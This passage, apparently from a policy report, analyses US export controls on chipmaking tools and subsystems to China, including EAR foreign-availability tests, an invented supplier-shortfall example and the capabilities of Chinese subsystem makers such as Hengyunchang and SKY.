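Allen's 2024 study for CSIS gives evidence that fabs were buying tools before they needed them. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases and would probably buy less. But tool sales in China barely fell the next year, from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $49.3 billion in 2025, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment industry's association. (Its figures cover more than 95 companies, so they are higher than the Select Committee's.) China's share of world sales fell from 42% to 37% because other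 countries bought more.

### The 7 nm ceiling

The clearest success of the tool controls is that Chinese fabs have advanced little beyond 7 nm. According to Epoch, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. McGuire notes that Nvidia last made a chip at 7 nm in 2020. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade, because it can't buy EUV machines and Chinese ones probably won't arrive until after 2030.

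This is largely due to the EUV ban, which began in 2019, when the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to supply SMIC. The ban worked because ASML was the only supplier of EUV machines, China had no stock of them, and no Chinese company was close to making one. Few other items meet all three conditions.

The controls seem to have limited the quantity of advanced chips less than their quality. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers. The Select Committee, by contrast, describes the growth of Chinese capacity for advanced logic chips as limited. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for, which fits Epoch's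 account.

A second Chinese company is approaching 7 nm. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters ordering several equipment companies to halt certain shipments to two sites of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business had been developing a 7 nm process since 2025 with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. The business planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Letters to individual companies take effect much faster than a new rule, but the development work was already well under way when these were sent.

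American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, one of Freifeld's sources said, and Hua Hong may be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese toolmakers. McGuire told Reuters that the order would have no effect unless it also covered the American companies' overseas subsidiaries.

### Have the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking?

In November 2024, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argued that US controls had "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. They wrote that Chinese fabs had come to see American suppliers as unreliable and gave orders to domestic and third-country companies instead. Two equipment companies with an interest in that conclusion, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, also argues that the controls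 gave Chinese toolmakers customers they had lacked.

Allen, who works at the same think tank, gives evidence beyond the 2015 roadmap that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. He cites a national science plan from 2006 and $1.3 billion in state support for Naura in 2021. He also notes that the United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines, so free trade doesn't guarantee that foreign suppliers keep their lead.

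One of Allen's examples can support either side. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, involving more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, so controls on YMTC can't have caused it. But the company was acting out of fear of future controls, after the US cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips in 2018. Allen accepts that controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic tools more, but doubts that this was enough to produce them faster.

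Sales data don't show how the controls have affected Chinese toolmakers' growth. According to the Select Committee, these companies' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. CSIS puts the 2023 share at 9.6%, and the research firm Bernstein puts it at about 15%. Deutsche Bank expects four Chinese companies alone to take 25–30% of the market in 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits*, which cites Reuters. Although these sources define the share differently, it was growing before October 2022 and has kept growing since, possibly faster.

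A comparison of the years before and after October 2022 has several problems as a test of the controls:

- Chinese companies had been preparing for controls since at least 2018, so the earlier years already include some of the effect.
- Stockpiling of foreign tools lowered the Chinese share in 2023 and 2024, and may raise it later when fabs need fewer imports.
- State funding and total demand for tools were growing as well.
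- Revenue measures orders. A toolmaker can double its sales of simple cleaning machines without getting any closer to an advanced etching tool.

Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that growth slowed because the companies were already absorbing about as much money as they could use, and the 2022 rules then cut off foreign parts and advice. He also allows that stockpiling of foreign tools may have temporarily reduced the orders that paid for research. His data leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, where spending may have grown most.

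Comparing types of product doesn't show what the controls achieved either. Allen cites Bernstein's finding that China's progress towards its 2015 targets depended mainly on how complex each product was, with equipment lagging behind chip design and manufacturing. Governments tend to control the products that are hardest to copy, so China would be slow to master those even if the controls had no effect.

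The controls most likely increased demand for Chinese tools but also made good ones harder to build. The extra demand appears in sales figures within a year or two. Losing access to foreign parts and engineers would slow technical progress, which sales figures hardly measure, so these figures probably make the controls look more counterproductive than they were.

### Lost revenue and research spending

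Toolmakers pay for research out of sales. Reinsch and colleagues argue that lost Chinese orders will therefore weaken American companies' technical lead, and with it the country's security. SemiAnalysis calls the industry's complaints about harm to its business far overblown. The record supports SemiAnalysis, since the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). But some of that growth came from stockpiling, which can't continue forever.

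Some executives have also played down the danger. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China were excluded from growth, customers would build the fabs elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". So far he looks right. In 2025 tool sales were flat in China but rose 90% in Taiwan and 15% worldwide. In the second quarter of 2026, worldwide sales reached a record $40.5 billion, according to SEMI (2026). But toolmakers could easily find other buyers during the AI boom, and might struggle to in a downturn.

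The loss to American companies also depends on where the business goes instead. If TSMC builds a fab that SMIC would have built, Applied Materials can still compete to equip it. If SMIC builds the fab anyway and buys from Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials loses the sale and its competitor has more to spend on research. The revenue argument is therefore much stronger against controls the United States imposes alone. Reinsch and colleagues themselves recommend fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join in.

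The direct cost of subsystem controls would instead fall on American makers of pumps and power supplies, which would lose Chinese customers. American toolmakers would lose no sales directly and might face weaker Chinese competitors, but China could retaliate by buying fewer of their machines.

### Chips, tools and subsystems compared

The entries for subsystems below are expectations, because no government has yet imposed broad controls on them.

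| | AI chips | Finished tools | Subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule measures | Processing performance and performance density | What the machine can do, and often who is buying it | Technical specifications, or use in a chipmaking tool |
| How easy the item is to hide | Easy: small, valuable and usable in any data centre | Hard to hide a machine, easier to hide the real buyer | Varies: a power supply is easy to ship, but large precision optics are not |
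| How many a buyer needs | Tens of thousands to train a leading AI model | Dozens of types per fab, often several of each | A few for a prototype, but hundreds or more a year for a toolmaker in volume production |
| How soon the effect is felt | Within months, unless the buyer has a stockpile | One to several years, because installed machines keep working | Once the toolmaker's stock runs out, and later still for fabs |
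| How long it lasts | While the limits stay in force and Chinese output stays low | Potentially decades for EUV, but much less where rival tools exist | Until a toolmaker qualifies a Chinese or uncontrolled replacement |

Chip controls act fastest because AI companies constantly need more chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that after the November 2026 rule, industry insiders thought China's supply might be disrupted in the short term. A stockpile of AI chips also loses value quickly as newer chips come out, but an NXT:1980i that a fab bought in 2024 will still print the same patterns in 2034 if the fab can get it serviced. Controls on tools therefore have to come before fabs start buying them, as the EUV ban did.

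A stockpiled subsystem is useful only while the toolmaker still builds the machine it fits. A Chinese company with 500 spare RF generators can keep delivering its current etching tool, but the next model may need a generator with different frequencies or faster pulses. A subsystem control could therefore hold back new models before it affected sales of existing ones.

Smuggling, by contrast, would help toolmakers more with developing new tools than with volume production. A toolmaker could probably obtain the handful of foreign generators it needs for development, but would have more trouble getting hundreds a year, with spare parts and technical support, once fabs started ordering the tool.

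## First test: can China buy the subsystem elsewhere?

A US control delays a Chinese toolmaker only briefly if a Japanese or Swiss company sells a comparable subsystem and can make enough of it. The American supplier loses its Chinese sales either way. US law has long had a test for this situation, but it compares foreign supply with China's military needs, and BIS rarely has to apply it. Estimating the effect on toolmakers requires more detail about who could supply them, how many units they could get and how soon.

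### The legal test

The test is in part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. An item has foreign availability if it meets four criteria:

- **Available in fact:** the country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source:** the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Comparable quality:** the item has the characteristics given on the Commerce Control List and resembles the US product in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life.
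- **Sufficient quantity:** there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.

For China, the legal test defines "sufficient quantity" as enough to meet the military's needs, which is a poor measure for subsystem controls. Fifty pumps a year might meet all of the Chinese military's needs but would be too few for a toolmaker that ships hundreds of machines a year. The test also counts Chinese production together with imports. Separating them gives a better estimate of delay, because a toolmaker can switch to a proven import much sooner than to a product that a Chinese company has yet to develop.

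BIS has to assess foreign availability if an exporter or trade association submits enough credible evidence that an item is available abroad, or if one of the government's technical advisory committees certifies that it is. The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide on an exporter's claim and 90 days to decide on a committee's. The Secretary can also start an assessment without a request, with no deadline. If the item is available, BIS normally has to lift the control. The president can keep the control for six months while the US government tries to persuade the supplier countries to stop selling the item, or for up to 18 months if the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control.

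These duties have two large gaps. They apply only to controls that BIS imposes for national security, so BIS can keep a control that also has a foreign-policy reason. They also cover only existing controls and refused licences, so Part 768 doesn't oblige BIS to run the test before it restricts a new subsystem, though an exporter could challenge the restriction afterwards.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 adds little that is binding. It repealed most of the 1979 law on which part 768 rests, but a transition clause kept the old rules in force. The Act requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing the quality and quantity of foreign items, including "a mechanism to address that disparity", but doesn't specify the mechanism. Its statement of policy discourages unilateral controls on widely available items but doesn't forbid them. It says such controls "generally are less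 effective" and should be limited to protecting specific US interests.

A stricter duty applies to "emerging and foundational technologies". When the government identifies these, the U.S. Code requires it to consider their development abroad and how well controls would limit their spread, and to invite public comment. BIS would probably have this duty only if it chose to treat subsystems as such technologies.

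BIS's *Office of Technology Evaluation* lists only one assessment, which concerns chipmaking tools. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI claimed that China was making plasma etching tools comparable to those under US export controls. BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) defined the controlled tools as those designed for features of 65 nm or less, with variation of no more than 10% across the wafer. BIS staff visited a Chinese toolmaker and a foundry, or contract chipmaker, that was using a Chinese-made etching tool.

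In February 2015, the Commerce Department found that the tools met all the criteria (Federal Register, 2015). It proposed removing the control from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral agreement that the US rule implemented. That May, ten months after SEMI's claim, a rule made the tools eligible for a licence exception (Federal Register, 2015). The evidence was good by the standards of such assessments, because BIS saw both the maker and a paying customer.

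### Counting the suppliers

A count of suppliers should start with every company whose version of the subsystem a toolmaker has already qualified, meaning tested and accepted for production. Companies with a promising but unqualified product belong on a separate list, with an estimate of how long qualification would take. Each entry should also list the supplier's country, or often two countries.

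The second country is where the company makes the product. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* notes that headquarters, factories and shipments follow different geographic patterns. The three big American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of tools to China in 2024, according to McGuire. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Sees Record 2025 Chip Tool Imports from Singapore, Malaysia* (2026), citing *Nikkei*, puts China's direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States at only about $2 billion in 2025, down more than 34%, which implies roughly $3 billion in 2024. It adds that imports from Singapore and Malaysia overtook imports from the United States in 2025. Even allowing for differences in what the figures include, most "American" tools evidently reach China from other countries.

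An older SEMI article, *European suppliers dominate vacuum subsystems market*, reports that European vacuum subsystem makers had also moved much of their manufacturing to Southeast Asia and Korea, while Japanese companies still made most of their products in Japan. If that remains true, a Japanese export control would stop most Japanese vacuum products, but a European one might not stop products that a European company makes in Korea.

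Foreign suppliers may also depend on American parts. McGuire told Congress that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced tools rely on sophisticated subsystems and other equipment that only American companies make, though he didn't name them. Such subsystems would be the best candidates for a control the United States imposes alone. A Japanese RF generator that contains American power transistors is a harder case. The end-use control already restricts some of these transistors, but the Japanese company might find substitutes elsewhere, so the transistor suppliers have to be counted too. Companies that file a claim under part 768 are supposed to list the controlled US parts in the foreign product and their value, which would supply some of the data.

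The toolmaker must then be able to use the rival product. A pump outside the chamber may need only a different mounting and cable. An RF generator also has to work with the machine's control software and deliver power to the plasma in the same way, or engineers will have to retune each process the machine runs. The best evidence that a rival product can be substituted is that a toolmaker already ships the same machine with either supplier's part.

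The last item is how many more units each rival could make, and when. Part 768 suggests looking at unused capacity, inventories, monthly production and orders. Spare capacity is probably small in 2026 because worldwide tool sales have been at record levels. But a rival already at full capacity can build another production line. This might take a year for a standard power supply and much longer for large precision optics.

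### A worked example

Suppose Chinese toolmakers buy 1,000 RF generators of a certain type each year (all numbers here are invented). An American company supplies 600, a Japanese company 300 and a Korean company 100. In the first year of a control, the Japanese company could make 250 more for China and the Korean company 50 more. By the third year, after expanding their factories, the Japanese company could make 600 more than it does now and the Korean company 200 more. Assume that the rival generators fit, that demand stays the same and that nobody has a stockpile.

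The shortfall is the number of units the control stops minus the extra units that uncontrolled suppliers can deliver, with a minimum of zero.

| Who imposes the control | Units stopped per year | Extra units, year 1 | Shortfall, year 1 | Extra units, year 3 | Shortfall, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 300 | 300 | 800 | 0 |
| United States and Japan | 900 | 50 | 850 | 200 | 700 |
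| United States, Japan and South Korea | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the United States acts alone, it stops 60% of supply but causes a shortfall of only 30%, which disappears by the third year. The American company loses 600 sales a year in every row. CSET warned that uncoordinated controls on chips and finished tools could likewise harm American industry with little effect on China's access. According to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), Congress sees coordination as a way to close off alternative sources and avoid putting American exporters at a disadvantage.

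Japan's participation matters most here, and the Japanese company has the strongest reason to oppose it, because its Chinese sales could rise from 300 to 900 generators if Japan stays out. South Korea's participation matters more than its 10% share suggests. If only South Korea stayed out, Chinese toolmakers could use the 150 Korean generators they'd get in the first year to develop and test several new machines, even if they couldn't deliver many. The Korean company would also become their only foreign supplier, and might expand faster than the table assumes.

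*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) defines a chokepoint as an input that is necessary for advanced chips and available only from the United States and its allies. By that definition, the generator is a chokepoint if all three governments act together, but not if the United States acts alone, even though an American company is by far the largest supplier.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If toolmakers need nine months to qualify the rival generators, they can use only about 75 of the 300 extra units in the first year, and the shortfall from a US control rises to 525. A stockpile of 300 generators would remove the original shortfall.

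Rivals can also backfill without spare capacity. The American company now has 600 generators to sell outside China. If toolmakers in other countries buy 300 of these instead of Japanese ones, the Japanese company can send 300 of its own to China, which again closes the first-year gap. This works only if toolmakers outside China have qualified both products, but many probably have for standard parts. A full order book is therefore weak evidence that a supplier can't backfill.

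### Are Japan and the United States the main suppliers?

McGuire cited no source for his claims that the United States and Japan supply the most subsystems and that many machines accept competing products. He concluded from them that Chinese toolmakers were significantly blunting US controls by buying from allied vendors, which were largely unrestricted. If he is right about the countries, an agreement between the United States and Japan would cover much of the market.

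The public data support this only in part. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Equipment Subsystems* values the 2022 market for subsystems, smaller modules and components at $46 billion, with subsystems making up about half. The three largest suppliers were Zeiss (German), MKS Instruments (American) and Edwards Vacuum (British). Japan could still rank second among countries if it has many medium-sized suppliers. Zeiss also distorts the comparison, because its lithography optics go mainly into ASML's machines and a Chinese toolmaker can't simply order them. But SEMI's article put European companies ahead in vacuum subsystems, so a US-Japanese agreement would probably leave a large gap there.

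Data on sales to China are worse. Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China’s semiconductor supply chain* estimated that Chinese suppliers would provide $391 million of subsystems to Chinese toolmakers and foundries in 2024, or 13.5% of what they used. That implies a total of about $2.9 billion, of which about $2.5 billion would come from foreign suppliers. Yole doesn't divide the foreign part by country. The non-American companies it names as well placed in China include VAT and Inficon, which are Swiss, and Horiba, which is Japanese. Customs statistics don't supply the missing figures, because they often group pumps and power supplies for chipmaking tools with those for other industries.

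McGuire's ranking is plausible but unproven, and it matters less than the ranking of suppliers for each subsystem. Japan might be the second-largest supplier overall but sell almost none of a particular valve.

His claim about competing products is better supported for some subsystems than for others. According to Yole, Chinese suppliers were starting to beat foreign ones on price in vacuum isolation valves, RF generators and the matching networks that connect generators to the plasma, which implies that toolmakers can change suppliers for these parts. But Yole also found that foreign companies remained strong in subsystems close to the wafer. Optical lenses, electrostatic wafer holders and gas-flow controllers for the most advanced processes were hard to find from Chinese suppliers. These parts directly affect the result on the wafer, so toolmakers probably can't switch between foreign versions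 as easily either.

### How the count goes wrong

Catalogues make substitutes look better than they are. BIS accepts catalogues, advertisements and trade-fair exhibits as evidence, though it warns that no single item is usually enough. A catalogue might show that two generators have the same power and frequency, but not whether one drifts after 5,000 hours or whether ten units from the same production line behave alike. The companies that file claims also want the control removed, which gives them an incentive to present a listed product as equivalent, and an analyst who believes them may reject a control that would have worked.

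Overlooking second-hand machines and spare parts causes the opposite error, making a control look more effective than it would be. A toolmaker can buy a used foreign etching tool and remove its pumps and generators. It can also get parts from a fab that orders more spares than it needs. In another invented example, a Chinese fab that makes older chips has 100 foreign etching tools with 800 generators between them, and 5% fail each year, so it needs 40 replacements. If it orders 60 and passes 20 to a toolmaker, the supplier may not notice. Ten fabs doing this would provide 200 generators, two-thirds of the first-year shortfall from a US control in the example above. A ban on spare parts would close this route, but would also affect fabs that had diverted nothing.

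Allied policy can change faster than a supplier can build a factory. In November 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had comparable restrictions on exporting and servicing chipmaking tools. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from those countries, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". But he thought the bill was much more likely to pass soon because it had been attached to the annual US defence bill.

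A count that assumes Dutch suppliers will never face export controls could therefore be out of date within months. Assuming that the Dutch government will cooperate would be just as risky, since a government that resents US pressure over finished tools may be less willing to restrict subsystems. It is safer to calculate the shortfall for each likely combination of countries, and to recalculate it when one of them changes its rules.

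## Second test: how hard is it for Chinese firms to make the subsystem?

Chinese firms already make some version of most subsystems. The hard part is making identical units that are good enough for an advanced tool, and then persuading toolmakers and fabs to use them. One Chinese maker of RF power supplies took about two years to win volume orders from its main customer. A Chinese pump maker was still selling only small batches to chip fabs six years after it announced that its pumps had passed testing. Estimates of difficulty are therefore useful only if they cover a particular product and use recent evidence.

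### What makes a subsystem hard to copy

Chip fabs demand much more of a subsystem than other factories do. SKY Technology, which calls itself China's largest supplier of dry vacuum pumps to the chip industry, told the Beijing Stock Exchange that a pump in a chip fab has to hold the pressure steady while corrosive gas and dust pass through it, and must rarely fail (RSM China, *Special Explanation of Financial and Accounting Questions*, 2026). RF power supplies have to be fast as well as precise. When an etching tool cuts holes 70 times as deep as they are wide, the supply has to measure and retune its power within microseconds, according to the *IPO Prospectus* (2025) of Hengyunchang (恒运昌), the leading Chinese maker of these supplies.

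A rival can measure a foreign pump by taking it apart, but that won't show which designs the maker tried and rejected, or how its engineers correct a production line when units start to vary. In *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2021), Will Hunt, Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson of CSET distinguished explicit knowledge, which a company can copy from documents or machines, from tacit know-how, which engineers learn on the job. About 1,100 Chinese nationals then worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned, but those who did brought valuable experience and often got top jobs. The study is mainly about complete tools, but a company that makes pumps or generators needs the same kind of experience.

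Testing takes a long time too. SKY says that a chip fab usually needs about a year to test one model of pump, and compares it with rival pumps on cost and service before ordering. Fabs keep a pump for 8 to 15 years, so even a year-long test can't show how it will age. An RF supply has to pass tests by itself, then on the machine, then in the chipmaking process and finally in a fab's production. Many fabs also follow "copy exactly", a practice Intel introduced in the 1980s, which requires later machines to match one that already works. A toolmaker that wants to switch to a Chinese part may therefore have to convince its customers as well as its own engineers.

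The market is small for the amount of research it requires. Hengyunchang spent 80 million yuan (about $11 million) on research in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its American rival MKS spent an average of $286 million a year from 2023 to 2025, though on a much wider range of products. MKS can also spread its costs over customers around the world, while Hengyunchang sells mainly to Chinese toolmakers. One of them, Piotech, provided 63% of Hengyunchang's revenue in 2024.

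A new supplier also needs a customer willing to risk using its parts. A faulty part can cause losses far greater than its price, and the fab bears some of the cost of testing. Piotech began developing and testing RF power supplies with Hengyunchang in 2018 and placed volume orders in 2020. Piotech also owns shares in Hengyunchang, so a supplier without such a committed customer may take longer.

### What has changed since 2021

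Hunt and colleagues expected China's progress in toolmaking to depend on foreign components, subsidies, copied information, returning engineers, and fabs willing to help refine Chinese tools. Few fabs were willing at the time, but of these factors, their willingness has probably changed the most. Yole Group says Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and their suppliers have become "close allies in a tech war", and attributes this to fear of losing foreign supplies at short notice rather than patriotism.

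Beijing reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese companies before it approves a fab expansion (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). TrendForce (2026) reports a further target of 70% by 2027 for equipment used in older processes. Both figures are for whole machines, so a Chinese pump maker benefits only if toolmakers choose its pumps.

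US controls have given Chinese suppliers a new opportunity to study foreign products. Fabs on the Entity List can't get their RF supplies serviced by the original makers, so Hengyunchang repairs and replaces the units. SKY earned 19 million yuan in 2024 from repairing dry pumps made by other companies. This work presumably teaches engineers how those products fail, which is hard to learn from a new one. Hengyunchang is also looking for know-how abroad. It set up a German subsidiary in November 2025, partly to do research, and plans to recruit senior specialists from overseas. A control on finished subsystems would not stop the repairs or the recruitment.

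Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress with simpler machines. Their share of the world market for etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024, according to CSET's later data, while their share of lithography hardly changed. This fits the argument that know-how matters most for the most complex products. Market shares are weaker evidence about subsystems, because a Chinese etching tool that gains market share may still contain an imported pump and generator.

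### How much Chinese toolmakers still import

In 2024, Yole forecast that Chinese suppliers would provide 13.5% of subsystems that year. Less than six years earlier, the share was only a few per cent. The forecast appears to be the latest public figure for all types together, but it covers purchases by fabs as well as toolmakers, so it probably includes many spare parts. Estimates like this involve a lot of modelling. TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Shipments* (2025), for example, combines historical data with econometrics and interviews to cover more than 160 subsystem suppliers.

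Chinese parts seem to lag behind Chinese tools. Zhou and Li (2026), analysts at the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, put the Chinese share of finished tools at 20% in 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) projects a rise from about 23% in 2025 to 39% in 2030. Unless the share of Chinese parts also rises, Chinese toolmakers will import more subsystems as they sell more tools, and a control would affect more of their production.

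The best data on a single type of subsystem are for RF power supplies. Chinese suppliers had under 7% of sales in China's market for RF power supplies for chipmaking in 2023, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, as cited by Hengyunchang. Hengyunchang puts their share at just under 12% in 2024. The whole market grew from 5.84 billion yuan in 2023 to 6.56 billion in 2024, the latter figure from Huajin Securities' *IPO Coverage of Hengyunchang* (2026), so Chinese suppliers' sales seem to have nearly doubled in a year.

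These shares depend heavily on the estimated size of the market. Zhu and Zhang (2024), in *Semiconductor RF Power Supplies*, valued the Chinese market, including Taiwan, at only $96.6 million in 2022, about an eighth of Frost & Sullivan's figure for mainland China in 2023. Frost & Sullivan includes the matching networks sold with the power supplies, which Zhu and Zhang may leave out. But if Zhu and Zhang's figure is right, Hengyunchang's total revenue in 2022 already equalled almost a quarter of the market. The trend in Frost & Sullivan's series is probably more reliable than the level.

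There is no comparable share for 2025, but Hengyunchang's sales suggest that growth may have paused. Its revenue fell 2% in 2025, and its *First-Quarter Report* (2026) shows that first-quarter revenue fell 12% from a year earlier. The company blames the 2025 decline on the timing of customers' orders. Rivals, including a Naura subsidiary that makes RF supplies, may also have taken some business.

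For other types of subsystem, the prospectus gives descriptions instead of percentages:

| Type | Examples | Supply from Chinese firms | Difficulty, according to Hengyunchang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma power | RF supplies, remote plasma sources | Very low | Extremely high |
| Instruments | Gas-flow controllers, vacuum gauges | Low, with no advanced versions | Extremely high |
| Optics | Lenses, gratings, laser sources | Fairly low, with no advanced versions | Extremely high |
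| Mechatronics | Wafer-handling robots, temperature control | Limited, with no complex advanced versions | Fairly high |
| Gas, liquid and vacuum | Gas lines, dry pumps, turbomolecular pumps | Medium, but mostly without advanced versions | Mixed; fairly high for turbomolecular pumps |
| Mechanical parts | Chambers, ceramics, electrostatic wafer holders | Fairly high, but low for advanced versions | Mostly solved, except for advanced tools |

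Hengyunchang has an interest in rating its own product as extremely difficult. The categories are also too broad for choosing what to control. For instance, the easiest category includes electrostatic wafer holders, even though Yole found advanced versions scarce in China.

A low Chinese share doesn't always mean a part is hard to make. Hengyunchang says Chinese toolmakers mostly import gas-flow controllers, partly because they make up little of a machine's cost. If a control stopped the imports, toolmakers would have a strong reason to test local versions. The Chinese share could rise much faster than its past growth suggests.

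### The suppliers and their funding

Most of the leading Chinese suppliers specialise in a few products. Hengyunchang's revenue was 529 million yuan (about $74 million) in 2025, partly from reselling Japanese and German pumps and Japanese gas-flow controllers. SKY, whose main chip-industry customers are fabs, sold 8,695 dry pumps in 2024, up from 5,440 in 2022. SKY's *Prospectus* (2025) acknowledges that Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan have decades of experience and products for many more uses.

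Fortune Precision (富创精密) makes mechanical parts and gas-delivery systems, and had revenue of 3.54 billion yuan in 2025. Sprint Precision (先锋精科) supplies chambers, liners and heaters to Naura, AMEC and Piotech. *Heater Business About to Take Off* (2026), a broker's report, says Sprint is one of the few Chinese companies with parts in volume production for etching and deposition tools at 7 nm and below. Sprint is also developing electrostatic wafer holders. Chengdu Chaochun makes coated parts and precision optics. Its *Prospectus* (2026) says some of its parts for other kinds of tool are still being made in small batches or tested by customers.

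In 2009 the Chinese government began the "02 Special Project", which assigned research on chipmaking equipment and other imports to companies and institutes, according to *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context* (Lee and Kleinhans, 2021). After 2014 it relied more on state-led investment funds that financed many companies at once. The third phase of the largest, the Big Fund, is expected to invest over $47 billion across the whole chip industry, but it is unclear how much of this will go to subsystem makers.

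Hengyunchang is one example of a supplier that has received public money. It has worked on three major national research projects, and its shareholders include funds linked to the state investment company SDIC and the state electronics group CETC. According to the Shenzhen government's *Selection Plan for the Bao'an Equipment Park*, the city plans to offer industrial land intended for Hengyunchang because the company's rented site is too small for it to expand.

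Private investors have also provided large sums. Hengyunchang went public in January 2026 at 92.18 yuan a share, according to a notice in the *China Securities Journal* (2026). If it sold all the shares planned in its prospectus, it raised about 1.56 billion yuan, nearly 20 times its research spending in 2025. Chengdu Chaochun hopes to raise 1.12 billion yuan. TrendForce's *China's Chip Equipment Industry Rides 2025 IPO Wave to Boost Localization* (2025) reports that suppliers to lithography toolmakers are turning to the stock market too.

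A lack of money is therefore unlikely to hold back the best suppliers. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that Chinese toolmakers would receive more funding than they could use efficiently. Yole warns that subsidies may lead some companies to pretend to work on semiconductors, or to take the money without trying to innovate.

Even real products may not earn a profit. Fortune Precision's sales grew 17% in 2025, but it made its first annual loss since going public, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked it to explain. Fortune Precision's *Reply on the 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes the exchange's calculation, from sales and volumes, that average prices fell 60% for the company's mechanical and electromechanical parts and 23% for its gas-delivery systems. Some of this could reflect a shift to smaller or simpler parts. But the company's stock of raw material over two years old, mostly standard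 parts for gas-delivery systems, also more than doubled in a year, and it wrote off most of that stock's value. Falling prices and unused stock suggest that Chinese suppliers can already make plenty of ordinary chambers and gas lines, so these would be poor candidates for a control.

### Judging difficulty from open evidence

An assessment should begin with an exact product, such as an RF supply for etching at 7 nm, because a Chinese firm may make the 28 nm version in volume but have only a prototype of a more advanced one. The analyst then looks for repeat orders from toolmakers. If there are none, the analyst finds out which tests the product has passed and how long similar products took to pass the rest. The analyst also checks which foreign components the product contains, since a control could cover those too. The resulting estimate should be a range of years rather than a single date.

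The table ranks the main kinds of open evidence by how reliably they show that a Chinese firm can supply a subsystem in volume.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prospectuses, annual reports and replies to stock exchanges | Audited sales, main customers and products in volume production | Companies publish late, leave out sensitive details and praise their own technology |
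| 2 | Tender results | A named buyer's choice of a product | One order may be a trial, and toolmakers often buy parts without a public tender |
| 3 | Customs records | Whether imports continue | Categories are broad, and the country of shipment may not be the maker's |
| 4 | Qualification announcements | That a product has passed some test | They often leave out the process, the customer and the quantity |
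| 5 | Patents | What a company is working on | A patent doesn't show that the product works reliably |
| 6 | Job adverts | Which skills a company lacks or wants | They show plans, and companies may never fill the posts |

The repair counts in SKY's audited documents are useful evidence, but they don't support the company's claim that quality is improving. Free repairs fell from 7.7% of the pumps under warranty in 2022 to 6.2% in 2024 and 4.0% in 2025, but the 2025 figure covers only six months. At the same pace, the full-year rate would be about 8%, slightly higher than in 2022.

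Customs records are better for measuring dependence than for identifying suppliers, since many American tools reach China from other countries. Applied Materials does half of its manufacturing in Singapore, according to CSET. The records can still show where in China equipment goes. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) used them to find that imports were increasingly concentrated in places with major fabs, such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. A steady flow of imported pumps to a toolmaker's home city would suggest that the toolmaker hasn't found a local replacement, provided no large fab nearby buys the same pumps.

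Hengyunchang's product list is a more useful guide to its abilities than its patents, which are hard to interpret. It had 296 patents at the end of 2025, of which 101 protected only the appearance of a product. Two of its product series, for 28 nm and for 7–14 nm, are in volume production, while one for 5 nm and below is still in validation. The company first recorded spending on this newest series in 2025. If it repeats the two-year timetable it had with Piotech, volume orders would begin in about 2027, but tests for a more advanced process could easily take longer. Hengyunchang has chosen Chinese suppliers for every component in its products but is still testing the all-Chinese versions, so it may depend on imported components for some time.

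### Early claims and old figures

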